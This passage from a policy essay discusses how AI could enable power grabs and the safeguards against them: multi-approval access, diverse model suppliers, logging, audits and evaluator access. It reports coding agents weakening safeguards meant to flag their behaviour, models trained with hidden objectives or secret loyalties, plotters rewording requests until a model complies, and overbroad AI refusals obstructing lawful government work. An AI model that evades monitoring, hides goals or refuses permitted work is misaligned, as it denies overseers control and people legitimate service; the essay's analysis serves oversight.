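A model has no salary, shares or security clearance to lose, so its owner cannot use those threats to make it obey. But the owner can retrain it, which no employer can do to an engineer. If a lab's leaders decide what its model refuses to do, the model will restrain them only as long as they want it to. Labs also have versions with few safeguards, which employees use for research. A chief executive who wanted to misuse AI could use one of those versions without changing the public model's principles.

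Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve access to such versions, or not training them at all. A lab could also train its research agents to refuse to insert secret loyalties, so that the chief executive would need human help to start inserting them. These measures work best if the lab introduces them before anyone wants to get around them, while its staff can still insist on them.

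Copies of one model also lack the variety of a human workforce. If ten officials receive an illegal order and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 percent, and that person may warn others. If ten copies of a model share the same weakness, they may all comply. A plotter can also keep rewording his request. If a model refuses 95 percent of wordings and each attempt is independent, he has a 64 percent chance of getting help within 20 tries, whereas a human colleague would become suspicious long before the twentieth.

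But uniformity would be a great strength if developers made the model refuse the right requests. Human staff often wait for somebody else to refuse first, whereas every copy of a model can refuse at once without knowing what the others are doing. To limit the damage from shared weaknesses, Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers. This works only if at least one developer has not accepted the same demands from the armed forces as the others.

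Hegseth's objection to Anthropic applies even more strongly to AI refusal. An official who wrongly refuses an order delays one case, and her superior can ask somebody else. A model that misreads a statute could obstruct an elected government in every office that uses it, following principles an unelected company wrote. If a model had refused to plan the National Guard's deployment to Los Angeles in 2025, it would have blocked an operation that an appeals court allowed to continue.

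That is a good reason to limit refusals to clear cases and to let legislatures set the rules, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose for government. In doubtful cases, the model could pass the order to a human official who would take legal responsibility for it. This would bring back some of the delay that automation removed, and Forethought accepts that safeguards which slow a government down have a real drawback when it faces foreign competitors. A government that automates only the clear cases would also keep some of the employees who could refuse orders.

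### Who reads the logs?

Outside overseers could make up for some of the scrutiny lost when staff no longer see the work. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, that the law treat the logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI is in some ways easier to watch than people, because it leaves records automatically and often writes out its reasoning, while officials can talk to each other without leaving any record.

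The logs are useful only if they exist and someone independent can see them. Many government contracts require the developer to keep no data. The agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Audits can look for loyalties that ordinary use would not reveal. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Auditors therefore need access that labs are most reluctant to give. Even then, they may fail if the lab has much better AI than they do, since the lab could hide a loyalty more skilfully than Marks's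 team did.

Labs have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a recent assessment showed that the lab can control what evaluators publish. The evaluators found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

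METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. That is more than an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement can usually do. But readers have to trust METR, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. An evaluator who discovered misuse by the company's leaders would need a right to report it that those leaders could not withdraw.

Overseers who read logs afterwards can expose a surveillance programme that runs for months, but they would be too late to stop a coup that takes one night. For military AI, Forethought therefore suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons act only on orders that several people have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Another version keeps lower-ranking officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general who wants to use them all still has to persuade the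 officers.
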